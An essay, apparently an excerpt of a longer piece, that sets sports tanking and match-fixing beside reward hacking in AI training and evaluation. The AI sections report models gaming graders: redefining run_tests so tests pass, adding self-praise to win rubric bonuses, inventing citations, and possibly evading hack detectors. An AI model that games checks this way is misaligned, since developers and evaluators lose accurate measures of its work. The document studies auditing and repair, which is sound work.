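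The effect of a judge's favouritism depends on how the developer uses its verdicts. On a leaderboard, favouritism moves one family of models up. In the knockouts that Zhang and colleagues use for training, every attempt comes from the same policy, so a preference for the whole family largely cancels out, but a preference for particular habits within the family would make those habits more common. If the developer also trains the judge and rewards it for agreeing with the model, accepting a wrong answer can increase both their rewards, so both can learn from the same mistake.

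## Looking for deliberate underperformance in the record of play

A team that loses on purpose can look much like one that is playing badly, so a single match rarely proves that a loss was deliberate. Economists compare how the same participants perform when losing would benefit them and when it wouldn't, then consider what else could explain the difference. An auditor can make the same comparison with pilot training runs and recorded attempts.

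A recent NBA rule change provides a simple example of the method. A player holding the ball when a quarter is about to end can try a heave, a very long shot that rarely goes in but can only help the team. Until the league changed the rule for the 2025/26 season, a miss lowered the player's shooting percentage. According to a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026), players took the shot on 58 percent of opportunities before the change and 94 percent afterwards. Efficient shooters and players in contract years had been the most reluctant, as one would expect if they were protecting their statistics.

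### The same league under three draft rules

Taylor and Trogdon (2002), in *Losing to win*, used changes to the NBA draft, in which teams take turns picking new players. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'*, an account of the research before its publication, gives these results:

| Season | How the league set the draft order | Teams out of the playoff race, compared with playoff-bound teams |
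|---|---|---|
| 1983/84 | Worse records earned better picks | About 2.5 times as likely to lose |
| 1984/85 | All seven non-playoff teams had an equal chance of the first pick | No significant difference |
| 1989/90 | Eleven non-playoff teams, with better odds for worse records | More than twice as likely to lose |

The ratios must refer to odds, since a team that already loses half its games can't lose 2.5 times as often. On that reading, a 50 percent chance of losing becomes about 71 percent.

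Eliminated teams are mostly weak and would lose more often anyway, so Taylor and Trogdon controlled for the quality of both sides and for home advantage. The 1984/85 season is evidence against another explanation, that players lose heart once the playoffs are out of reach. Players had as much reason to lose heart that season, but finishing last brought no advantage in the draft, and the extra defeats did not appear.

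The design is weak because it has only one season under each rule. Anything else that changed between seasons could have contributed, and a moderate difference could fail to reach significance in a single season. Price, Soebbing and colleagues (2010), in *Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited*, extended the comparison to every NBA game from 1977 to 2007. They gave each team and each season its own baseline so that a persistently weak team or an unusual year would not look like a response to the draft. Late-season losing was most common in the seasons with the largest incentives to finish last. The league has changed the lottery several times, but *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026) still finds that some of the worst teams can gain by losing every season.

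### Lost motivation in hockey

Fornwagner (2017), in *Incentives to lose revisited*, studied 23,226 games from 26 seasons of the National Hockey League, which also favours weak teams in its draft. Teams that missed the playoffs lost 58.6 percent of their games before elimination and 64.2 percent afterwards. This raw gap is hard to interpret because the weakest teams are eliminated first and so play more of the games in the second group. After adjusting for home advantage, both teams' records and lasting differences between teams, Fornwagner found that elimination lowered the chance of winning by about 8 to 26 percentage points in 17 of the seasons. In the other nine, the effect was not statistically significant.

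Disappointment could explain these defeats too, so Fornwagner looked at who goes on the ice, which the players don't decide. The measure of a player's quality was roughly the goals the team scored minus the goals it conceded while that player was on the ice. Before elimination, a player one standard deviation better than average got about 21 seconds more ice time per game than an average player. After elimination, such a player got about 3 seconds less than average. Teams also made slightly fewer player changes after elimination, about 379 a game instead of 384.

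This is good evidence that lost motivation among the players isn't the only explanation, but weaker evidence that the draft was the cause. Fornwagner's data don't show whether the replacements were young players gaining experience, or whether more key players were injured late in the season. A team with nothing left to play for might try out its young players even without a draft. The NBA's equal-odds season helps separate these explanations, but hockey had no such season because every version of its draft gave some reward for losing.

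Not every league shows the effect. Fornwagner cites a study by Borland and colleagues that found no drop in effort in Australian football, which they attributed to the small benefit of finishing lower.

### The eighth win in sumo

Sumo provides a sharper test because the incentive depends on a single bout. Wrestlers in the top ranks fight 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins guarantee a rise in the rankings, and seven or fewer mean a fall. Duggan and Levitt (2002) estimated in *Winning Isn't Everything* that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with about 3 for any other win. A wrestler who enters the last day at 7–7 therefore has much more to gain than an opponent at 8–6 has to lose, so both could benefit from fixing the bout.

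Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good, 19.6 percent would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. The actual shares were 12.2 and 26.0 percent. On day 15, the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, even compared with other bouts between the same two men. The excess was about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear effect on day 11.

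If fixing explains all of the excess wins, about half of these last-day bouts were fixed. An evenly matched wrestler wins half of the honest bouts and all of the fixed ones, so a 75 percent win rate requires equal numbers of each.

To test whether wrestlers were just trying harder when they needed the win, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next bout between the same two wrestlers. Those who had won when they needed the eighth win lost this next bout about 10 percentage points more often than the surrounding bouts. By the meeting after that, their results were back to normal. Wrestlers who had needed the win and lost had no such dip. Repaying a favour explains this pattern, while extra effort on one day doesn't.

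The excess wins also disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing, and in matches where the opponent was in the running for a prize. The second result is weaker evidence of match-fixing, because an opponent with a prize at stake would try harder even if no matches were fixed. Wrestlers who had met more often in the past year had more chances to trade favours, but contrary to prediction, they did no better when they needed the win.

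Statistics could not identify which bouts were fixed. The first clear proof of match-fixing in sumo came in February 2011, from text messages on phones that police had confiscated during a gambling investigation.

### Changing one clause in a pilot run

An AI developer can repeat a training run with a different reward, whereas a league can't replay a season under different rules. The auditor starts several runs from the same model, with the same tasks in the same order, and in half of them changes only the suspect clause of the reward. The auditor then counts how often each version produces the behaviour listed as worse.

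Suppose a reward function gives −1 for a wrong answer but ignores attempts that time out. In the comparison runs, a timeout also earns −1. If timeouts become common only under the original reward function, the exemption for timeouts is the cause. Hard tasks or a general drift towards longer answers could also cause timeouts, but they would do so under both reward functions.

The number of runs matters more than the number of attempts within each run. Deng and colleagues found that even training runs with identical settings vary, so a million attempts from one run of each version can't show whether the clause or chance caused a difference in timeout rates. If the clause made no difference, the chance that the original version's runs would have all the highest timeout rates is 1 in 20 with three runs of each version and 1 in 252 with five.

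Wang, Hao and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria. They trained a model with four billion parameters on such scores and, in some runs, added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise. They kept the score without the bonus as a measure of quality. They dated the onset of hacking to the first training step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature had passed their thresholds. Because the date depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

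For an instruction-following task, they report:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Association with good answers in the first 60 steps (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| A particular format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | – | – |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Features already associated with good answers became common sooner, probably because training reinforced both together. The same pattern appeared in a set of health questions, where hacking began at steps 68, 91 and 460 and one bonus again had no effect. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

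Comparison with a run that used the clean reward made the damage easy to see. The model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training with the clean reward and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

These dates show that a short pilot can miss flaws. A pilot stopped after 100 steps would have revealed only two of the six exploited flaws, and even the full runs did not reveal the other two. Outside an experiment, a developer has no clean score to compare with the reward, so Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that tries to identify when exploitation began from the training logs alone.

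### Changing what a finished model is told

A trial evaluation needs a different comparison. A finished model's weights don't change during the test, so a new scoring clause can affect its behaviour only if the model has information about it. The auditor therefore keeps the tasks fixed and changes the description of what earns credit. The same approach can help detect models that deliberately underperform, for example because they have read that a high score will lead to restrictions.

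In a November 2026 study of fake citations, Naboulsi had each model answer the same 900 questions with and without a request for at least two academic citations, changing nothing else in the prompt. Among models that had been through post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), the share of answers with a fake citation rose from 34 percent without the request to 74 percent with it.

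Longer answers have more room for citations, so a third prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. It produced fake citations in 45 percent of answers, which means length alone can't explain the increase. Three of the four models that had not been through post-training instead faked citations less often when asked for them, but the fourth did so more often.

The experiment shows that the request changes the behaviour, but not that a reward for citations created the habit, because a model that simply follows instructions might also invent sources when told to provide some. Naboulsi accepts this and says settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

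### Auditing recorded attempts

Developers can also look for hacking in the attempts they already have. In September 2026, the Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, described an audit of 4,352 trajectories from a model trained to do office work with tools and files. The audit had three stages:

1. Programs screened for known kinds of manipulation and for warning signs, such as a high reward for very little work.
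2. Reviewers read each trajectory in the context of its task, and every suspicious one got an independent second review.
3. The team checked the most serious cases against the raw record of tool use and scoring.

The team confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and it left the case open when evidence was missing. It confirmed four cases, or about 0.1 percent, all of them repeated attempts at the same task.

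This suggests that the fault lay more in the task than in a general habit of the model, as the team also concluded. It also means that 4,352 overstates the independent evidence. Another thousand attempts at the same tasks would reveal little about flaws in tasks outside the sample. Because the standard of proof was strict, the true number of hacks may be higher.

Earlier in the project, the Accio Team had found that its method of choosing training tasks could promote hacking. One task required a tool that didn't work, so nobody could complete it properly, but the model sometimes passed by reading the database behind the service. A filter that kept tasks the model occasionally passed would have selected this one, and training on it would have reinforced the exploit.

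Some evaluators now change scores based on such audits. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, introduced a rule for the command-line tasks in its Coding Agent Index. Naboulsi reports that "Flagged attempts are scored zero", and copying a reference solution from the web is one ground for a flag. Counting these attempts as zero is better than leaving them out, which would create a discard rule. But an honest failure also scores zero, so an agent that can't solve a task has nothing to lose by trying a hack that might escape detection.

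### When the detector is wrong

Detector errors can therefore change a ranking. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest successes and misses 39 percent of hacks, the miss rate Ren and colleagues found for theirs. An agent that honestly solves 60 percent of the tasks then scores 57. An agent that honestly solves 55 percent and hacks another 15 percent scores about 58.

False alarms are a particular problem when hacking is rare. A screening program that caught three of the four hacks in 4,352 attempts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would flag about 46 attempts, 43 of them honest. An audit therefore needs further review after the first screen, unless the auditor has planted the opportunities to hack and can detect their use with certainty.

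Naboulsi describes in unusual detail how an audit can go wrong. A program looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web access then judged any that the program could not confirm. On 50 citations, the two together agreed with a human 96 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the databases alone. But 88 percent of those citations were real, so a system that approved everything would have scored 88 percent.

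A second check used 150 citations and deliberately included more fakes. Accuracy, weighted to reflect the full set, was 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for approving every citation. The system found 78 percent of the fakes. Of the 60 citations in the sample that the judge had called fake, 12 were real. Naboulsi labelled all the citations alone, so the check did not measure how often two people would have agreed.

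The second check also showed that many fake citations had passed the database check and never reached the judge. Naboulsi had the judge examine 6,852 of the citations that had passed. With those corrections, the difference between asking for citations and asking for a long answer grew from about 13 percentage points to 28. The direction of the result stayed the same, but its size depended heavily on the detector.

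The judge also became harsher during the study. It labeled 37 percent of the first 16,500 citations fake, then 49 percent of the next 7,500 and 50 percent of the last 7,980, although the mix of material barely changed. It checked fewer sources for part of that time, but its verdicts stayed harsher after it returned to its earlier level of checking.

If an auditor judged all the runs with the suspect clause one week and all the runs without it the next, drift like this in the judge could account for an entire 12-point difference between them. The auditor should mix the two sets in random order, hide which is which, and re-judge some attempts at the end. Naboulsi re-judged 500 citations and found no sign that the judge's changes had affected some prompts more than others, though the sample was too small to rule this out.

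### What a clean record leaves open

An AI developer can run a much better experiment than any league has had. Taylor and Trogdon had three seasons to compare, and the teams, players and draft prospects changed along with the rule. A developer can choose at random which training runs include the suspect clause and repeat the comparison until the result is clear.

Neither kind of record can reveal a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, so before deployment this comparison can supplement an inspection of the rule but can't replace that inspection. The extra-time rule in the 1994 Caribbean Cup applied in five matches and caused trouble in only one. An auditor who had only the records of the other four would have found nothing wrong.

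## Repairing the rule and testing the repair

Most flaws have several repairs, and two repairs that close the same loophole can differ in their drawbacks and in who bears them. For example, UEFA's World Cup qualifiers compare runners-up, and Csató found four ways to make such comparisons safe.

### Four ways to compare runners-up

Bulgaria could gain by conceding a goal in Luxembourg because the organisers ignored matches against whichever team finished last. Every group had six teams by then, so counting all the matches would have removed this incentive. For qualifiers with groups of different sizes, Csató proposes four mechanisms, labelled A to D. All four meet the conditions of the theorem on safe comparisons, so no team can gain by conceding more goals.

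Under Mechanism A, the organisers avoid the comparison by either making all the groups the same size or treating every runner-up alike whatever the size of its group. In qualifying for the 2008 European Championship, the top two advanced from six groups of seven and one group of eight. No team could gain by losing, but teams in the larger group had an extra rival for the same two places.

Under Mechanism B, the organisers decide before play starts which matches to discard. The extra team in each larger group comes from the weakest pot in the draw, so the organisers can announce that matches against that team won't count in the comparison, wherever it finishes. If that team comes second, they ignore its matches against the team from the next-weakest pot instead.

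Luxembourg came from the weakest pot, so Bulgaria's choice in the invented scenario would have looked like this:

| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the group | 18 | 16 |
| Points against Luxembourg (ignored) | 6 | 4 |
| Points that count among the runners-up | 12 | 12 |

Conceding the goal no longer gains anything. It also gains nothing in the other scenario, where Bulgaria did better by winning 4–1 than 4–0, because Bulgaria would have had 12 counted points either way. In the real 2018 qualifiers, seven of the nine teams from the weakest pot finished last, so the change would have affected the counted matches in only two groups.

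Strong teams, however, know in advance which matches matter less and may ease off in them. Csató considers this a minor drawback, since those matches still count in the group table and the old rule had much the same weakness. The rankings used to fill the pots can also be badly wrong. Greece came from the top pot in qualifying for the 2016 European Championship but finished last in its group. Under Mechanism B, its rivals would have kept their results against the group's worst team in any comparison.

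Mechanism C counts only matches against teams that finished higher. It suits comparisons of third-placed teams, and the qualifiers for the 2018 European handball championship used it that way. For a runner-up in a group of six, it would count only two of the team's ten matches. Csató advises against relying on so few matches when the stakes are high, as they were for the 2018 World Cup, where every team was guaranteed at least $9.5 million.

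Mechanism D changes how the organisers fill the pots for the draw. They usually start from the top, which gives the larger groups an extra weak team. Csató would start from the bottom, so that the extra team is a strong one. With 53 teams in nine groups, eight groups would have six teams and the ninth would have five, with nobody from the top pot. In the simplest version, the winners of the six-team groups qualify, and the organisers compare their runners-up with the winner of the five-team group. Each of these nine teams has four teams below it, so the organisers can count eight matches for each. The winner of the five-team group doesn't qualify directly, but it also didn't have to face a team from the top pot.

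Csató recommends B or D when equal groups are impossible. Since all four mechanisms rule out the same kind of manipulation, the choice between them is mainly about fairness. Organisers have sometimes accepted considerable unfairness to get a safe rule. In qualifying for the 1990 World Cup, runners-up in the groups of five qualified automatically, while those in the groups of four had to compete for two places.

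Evaluators who suspect that some of their tasks are broken can borrow Mechanism B. They can run the tasks on models that aren't being ranked, drop the tasks that look broken, and publish the final list before any entrant starts. Any broken tasks they miss will add some noise to the benchmark, but no entrant can change which tasks count by failing one.

### When second place is better than first

None of these mechanisms helps when a team wants to finish second to get an easier opponent in the next round. Csató estimated this risk for the 2022 World Cup, where the winner of each group played the runner-up of a paired group. The two groups in a pair finished at different times, so teams in the later group knew whom they would meet.

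The simulation looked for cases in which the earlier group's winner had a lower Elo rating than its runner-up, so the leader of the later group would prefer to finish second. The program added up to five goals to the score of the leader's last opponent and checked whether the leader dropped to second place. The probability of such an opportunity was about 25 percent.

Csató also weighted each opportunity by the rating gap, divided by 100 and then by the number of goals the leader had to concede. A gap of 150 points counts as 1.5 if the leader needs to concede one goal and as 0.5 if the leader needs to concede three. This gives more weight to opportunities that are more tempting and easier to take.

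The least disruptive remedies keep the tournament format. After the draw, organisers can relabel the groups to change which ones are paired and which finishes first, or they can reorder the matches. Together, these changes lowered the risk by no more than 3 percentage points. Csató concludes that organisers need more radical changes, such as scheduling later matches in response to earlier results or letting the best group winners choose their opponents.

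A random draw for the first knockout round also restores the incentive to win, because group winners are drawn against runners-up, who are weaker on average. Letting teams choose their opponents at a World Cup would either lengthen the tournament or need extra constraints that make it less fair, and it would give an advantage to the teams that played their group matches last.

### Changing the rule or punishing the exploit

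Organisers can also leave the rule as it is and punish teams that take advantage of it. After the deliberate own goal against Thailand in 1998, FIFA banned the Indonesian defender, Mursyid Effendi, from international football for life. The ban did not change the bracket that had made second place more attractive.

The NBA tried fines shortly before it changed its draft rules. Bellus (2026), in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*, reports that the league fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 and the Indiana Pacers $100,000 for "overt tanking" in the 2025/26 season. Utah still received the second pick in the 2026 draft. A fine that leaves the prize in place works only if it exceeds the prize's value, and $500,000 is a small sum for an NBA team.

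The same calculation applies to a penalty in training. If an exploit gains G and a detector catches it with probability d, a penalty P removes the average gain only if

d × P ≥ G.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, shows what happens near this limit. Researchers trained it on programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests would check its answers. They left a loophole that let the model replace this function by defining its own run_tests. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 percent of attempts. In every training run without a safeguard, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps, and the resulting models exploited it 79 percent of the time in later tests.

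The researchers then tried detecting the hacks and either penalising them or leaving them out of the training update. They ran each combination three times.

| Detector | Penalising flagged attempts | Leaving flagged attempts out |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Reads the model's internal activations, about 80% accurate during training | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
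| Language-model judge, about 50% accurate during training | Still gave protection, but the model learned less coding | Two runs learned to hack |

Penalties worked better than leaving out the hacks, probably because they discouraged hacking. A hack that the detector caught earned no more than an honest failure and much less than a correct answer. Leaving out the hacks only stopped training from reinforcing them directly. With filtering, hacking rose slowly even when the detector was perfect, because the filter let through attempts that solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the tests. Training kept reinforcing the overwriting, which then appeared in attempts that did not solve the problem. An auditor's list of worse behaviour should therefore include tampering with the tests, even when the answer is right.

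A penalty with a detector that was right 90 percent of the time failed in one of the three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent. The rewards explain why. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and an answer that passed earned 3.5. The penalty was 3, so a hack earned 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed. Its average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

Hacking therefore still earned more reward than honest work on problems that the model would otherwise almost always fail. If the model solves a problem honestly with probability s, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s on average, which is less than the 0.8 from hacking when s is below 10 percent. Raising the penalty to about 3.4 would have removed the gain from hacking even at s = 0. If the detector caught only half of the hacks, the penalty would have to be 6. Larger penalties also do more harm when the detector flags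 honest work, so they can't fully make up for an inaccurate detector.

The detectors' accuracy also fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training in runs where the model learned to hack. In one run, the answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. There were too few runs to establish that evasion caused the drop.

Another approach, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model to exploit the environment during training and then remove the instruction, in the hope that the model will exploit environments only when instructed to. The protection was uneven, and the instruction that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

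Removing the loophole was the simplest repair, and models trained without it hacked about 0 percent of the time. Punishment is useful for exploits that the designer can't remove or hasn't found. Models punished using a perfect detector solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers and remains unexplained.

### Shaping rewards without moving the goal

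Some repairs of AI rules come with a proof. One addresses a common problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a reward only at the end of a long task and rarely gets that far by chance. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, but these can create loopholes. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned a reward for moving towards the goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start.

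They proved that a particular form of shaping is safe. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations that look more promising. Moving from s to s′ then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the amount by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. Over three steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

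Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the start and end remain. If every situation that ends an attempt has zero potential, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Adding the same amount to every policy's return can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

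For the bicycle, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal in metres, with no discounting. Riding a metre closer adds 1 to the reward and riding a metre farther away subtracts 1, so riding a full circle adds nothing in total.

The condition on endings is easy to overlook. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and the designer forgets to give crashes a potential of zero. A crash 10 metres from the goal then collects 90 in shaping rewards, while a crash at the start collects none. If the bonus for arriving is small, a fast rider who often crashes near the goal may outscore a careful one who stops halfway. With zero potential at every ending, all of these attempts collect 100, so the shaping can't change how they rank. Attempts that run out of time also need a final potential of zero.

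Shaping of this kind also preserves the optimal policy when that policy is bad. In the earlier crash example, the optimal policy from 30 steps away was to crash at once, and no potential can change that. The designer has to repair the underlying reward. One way is to keep +1 for the goal and −1 for a crash but replace the step cost with a discount factor of 0.99, so that a slower success is worth less but still positive.

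| Worse | Better | New returns (worse / better) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 40 steps | Reach it in 30 | 0.68 / 0.75 | Pass |
| Crash on step 29 | Reach the goal in 30 | −0.75 / 0.75 | Pass |
| Crash on step 1 | Reach the goal in 30 | −1 / 0.75 | Pass |
| Crash on step 1 | Stand still until time runs out | −1 / 0 | Pass |
| Crash on step 1 in 40% of attempts, otherwise reach the goal in 30 | Stand still until time runs out | 0.05 / 0 | Fail |

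The new reward passes all four of the original tests. It fails the added one, which compares a gamble with standing still.

The old reward had the same fault, because standing still returned −10, but nobody had put the pair on the list. The crash penalty would have to be about 750 for the agent to prefer standing still to any policy that crashes more than once in a thousand attempts. An unskilled learner may then learn to stay still, as Knox and colleagues warned. Potential-based shaping doesn't remove that difficulty, because it leaves clumsy driving ranked below standing still.

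### Scoring answers so that guessing doesn't pay

Most question-and-answer benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring encourages language models to state falsehoods with confidence. They propose setting a confidence threshold t and telling the model what it is. A right answer then earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t).

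A model that is right with probability p gains on average from answering if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at 80 percent confidence and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 at 70 percent.

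The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and one of them guesses the other 40 and gets a quarter of them right:

| Agent | Usual scoring | Scoring with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 60, abstains on 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Answers 60, guesses 40 | 70 | −20 |
| Answers nothing | 0 | 0 |

A script that answers nothing now beats an agent with 70 right answers, which may or may not be a flaw, depending on the use. At t = 0.75, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, a penalty that may suit medical advice better than a pub quiz. At t = 0.5, the same agent would score 40 and beat the script. The evaluator should choose t based on how much harm an error would do, then check that the resulting ranking matches the written list of worse behaviour.

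The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes its average score. If only first place matters, an agent that trails by half a point with one question left should guess even at 30 percent confidence, because it is certain to lose if it abstains. Publishing a ranking can therefore bring back some of the guessing that the scoring rule removed.

The same formula can help with impossible tasks, where agents have an incentive to cheat because no honest attempt can succeed. An evaluator could let the agent report that a task is impossible, check the report, and give it 1 point if correct and −3 if not. If the agent would otherwise score 0, reporting raises its expected score only when it is more than 75 percent sure that the task is impossible. An agent could still score as much by cheating undetected, so the evaluator would also need to secure the tests.

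### The NBA moves the reward for losing

In May 2026, the NBA's owners voted 29–1 to change the draft lottery, starting with the 2027 draft. Under the previous version, which PBS says ran for eight years, the worst teams each had a 14 percent chance of the first pick. The new version shares 37 lottery balls among 16 teams, according to Sporty's *NBA approves draft lottery changes in effort to curtail tanking*. Hoops Rumors gives the distribution:

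| Team's finish | Balls each | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records in the league | 2 | 5.4% |
| Fourth-worst to tenth-worst | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 1 | 2.7% |

The league has two conferences of 15 teams. The top six in each go straight to the playoffs, and the next four enter a play-in for the last two places. The seventh and eighth teams play each other, and the winner qualifies. The loser then plays the winner of the game between the ninth and tenth teams for the remaining place.

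At the bottom of the table, the repair works as the league intended, because a team that drops from fourth-worst to third-worst now loses a lottery ball. Teams still have one small reason to finish in the bottom three, since those teams can't fall below the 12th pick. The lottery covers all 16 picks, so four of the other 13 teams must take picks 13 to 16.

Further up the table, losing still improves a team's odds in several places:

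| Worse result | Change in the chance of the first pick | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing 11th instead of 10th | 5.4% to 8.1% | A place in the play-in |
| Finishing 9th instead of 8th | At most 2.7% to 5.4% | A second chance if it loses its first play-in game |
| Losing the game between 7th and 8th | 0 to 2.7% | A certain playoff place |

The drop from tenth to eleventh looks the most tempting. A tenth-placed team has to win two games to reach the playoffs, so if it has an even chance in each, it qualifies 25 percent of the time. Finishing eleventh gives up that chance but adds 2.7 percentage points to the team's chance of the first pick. Considering only the first pick, the trade makes sense if that pick is worth more than about nine playoff places. For a team with only a 10 percent chance of getting through the play-in, the threshold is about four. The extra ball also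 improves the team's chances of other high picks.

Losing the game between the seventh and eighth seeds is a worse trade. TSN includes each conference's eighth seed among the lottery teams, which suggests that a team keeps its lottery ball even if it loses that game and then qualifies by winning the next one. A team with a 60 percent chance of winning the second game would still give up a 40 percent chance of a playoff place to add 2.7 percentage points to its chance of the first pick.

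Basketball writers noticed the same shift. Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects tanking to move up the standings, to teams that could reach the play-in but choose to fall out of the race. Engelmann (2026), in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, calls 11th in the conference the best place to finish. Engelmann also wrote on 1 December that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years. That is an encouraging sign but an early one, because teams have usually waited until the second half of the season to start resting their best players.

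If the best teams get no balls and some weaker teams get three, then somewhere in the table a team must gain balls by finishing lower, so no such arrangement could have removed the incentive completely. The league could only choose where to put these steps, and it put them where a team also gives up a chance at the playoffs. That is a reasonable choice because the loss offsets much of the gain. Equal odds for all 30 teams would remove the incentive, but the draft would no longer help weak teams.

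The new version already helps the worst teams less. A team that finished last every year would get the first pick about once every seven years on average under the old odds and about once every 18 under the new ones. Another rule bars teams from picking in the top five three years in a row, counting the 2025 and 2026 drafts. Hoops Rumors suggests that this rule is why Memphis cast the only vote against the plan. Before the rule existed, Memphis had traded for a pick that could turn out to be Utah's in 2027. Utah had already picked in the top five twice, so the rule lowered the value of that pick.

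The league sensibly prepared for mistakes in two ways. The new lottery expires after three drafts unless the owners renew it, and the league can now reduce a tanking team's odds or move its pick. Unlike the fines, these penalties directly affect the draft pick a team hopes to gain by tanking. Ziller's question of how anyone will recognise a team that drops out on purpose still applies.

### Bigger changes at the World Cup

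FIFA chose 12 groups of four for the 2026 World Cup to avoid the collusion that groups of three would have encouraged. The top two in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advanced. But in simulations, the share of last-round matches with nothing at stake was about double that of the old 32-team tournament. The simulations did not include groups of three, so the increase doesn't show that FIFA chose the worse of its two plans for 48 teams.

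Much of the increase came from weaker teams entering. Csató and Gyimesi found that the share of groups in which two teams win their first two matches rose from 7.8 to 20 percent. In those groups, both leaders have qualified before they play each other. Letting third-placed teams through gave the two losing teams something to play for, which partly offset the effect of admitting weaker teams. France and Norway, for example, had both qualified before they met in 2026. Norway changed ten players, and its coach said, "I could not care too much about that game now".

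A smaller repair might have saved the original plan. Csató and Gyimesi cite work by Stronka that modelled the groups of three with two changes: a schedule that depends on earlier results and a tie-breaking lottery weighted by goal difference. In that model, the expected number of matches open to collusion fell from 5.5 to 0.26, because teams can't safely agree on a score when they don't know who would win the tie-break. The drawback is that a team could be eliminated by lottery, which many supporters would find harder to accept than a dull match.

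### When patches invite new loopholes

AI developers can repair a rule far more often than a sports league can, and that creates its own problem. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments in which a language model earned rewards under a written set of rules. For 32 of them, they took real regulations and removed the corrections that authorities had later made to close loopholes. They never told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found a profitable one, the system wrote a patch forbidding it and added the patch to the rules for the next round.

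Training rediscovered about 61 percent of the real corrections. In an environment based on American drug patents, the model first exploited a provision that let manufacturers repeatedly delay cheaper copies, which Congress had restricted in 2003. It then used payments to competitors, which the Supreme Court had opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later it found methods that were still legal in 2026 but would be restricted by proposed laws. This suggests that a regulator could run such a search before a rule takes effect.

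Liu and colleagues extended five of the environments to 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Many of the later loopholes used the same basic mechanism as an earlier one but complied with the wording of the patch. Increasing the scoring penalties by up to 20 times delayed the first success but made little difference to how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found.

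The setting made this result more likely. The reward gave extra credit for beating the best score so far, and each successful strategy became illegal in the next round, so the setup favoured new strategies. Language models also wrote the patches and simulated their consequences. A careful engineer who understood the mechanism might have closed the loophole sooner. But engineers also write many real patches quickly, in response to one incident, and those patches may fail in the same way.

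The programming experiment with Qwen3-4B illustrates the difference between blocking one exploit and removing the access that makes it possible. A developer could add a check that rejects any answer defining run_tests, but the model might then change how the program compares two values, so that every test appears to pass. Running the tests in a separate process that the answer can't modify prevents both exploits, because both depend on changing the process that runs the tests.

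### Patch the clause or rebuild the rule

A patch is enough when the flaw comes from one provision and the designer can show that changing it restores the property. Counting matches against a fixed opponent meets that standard because a theorem shows that the new rule has the property. Moving the tests out of the model's reach nearly meets it, but the auditor still has to look for other ways to alter the result.

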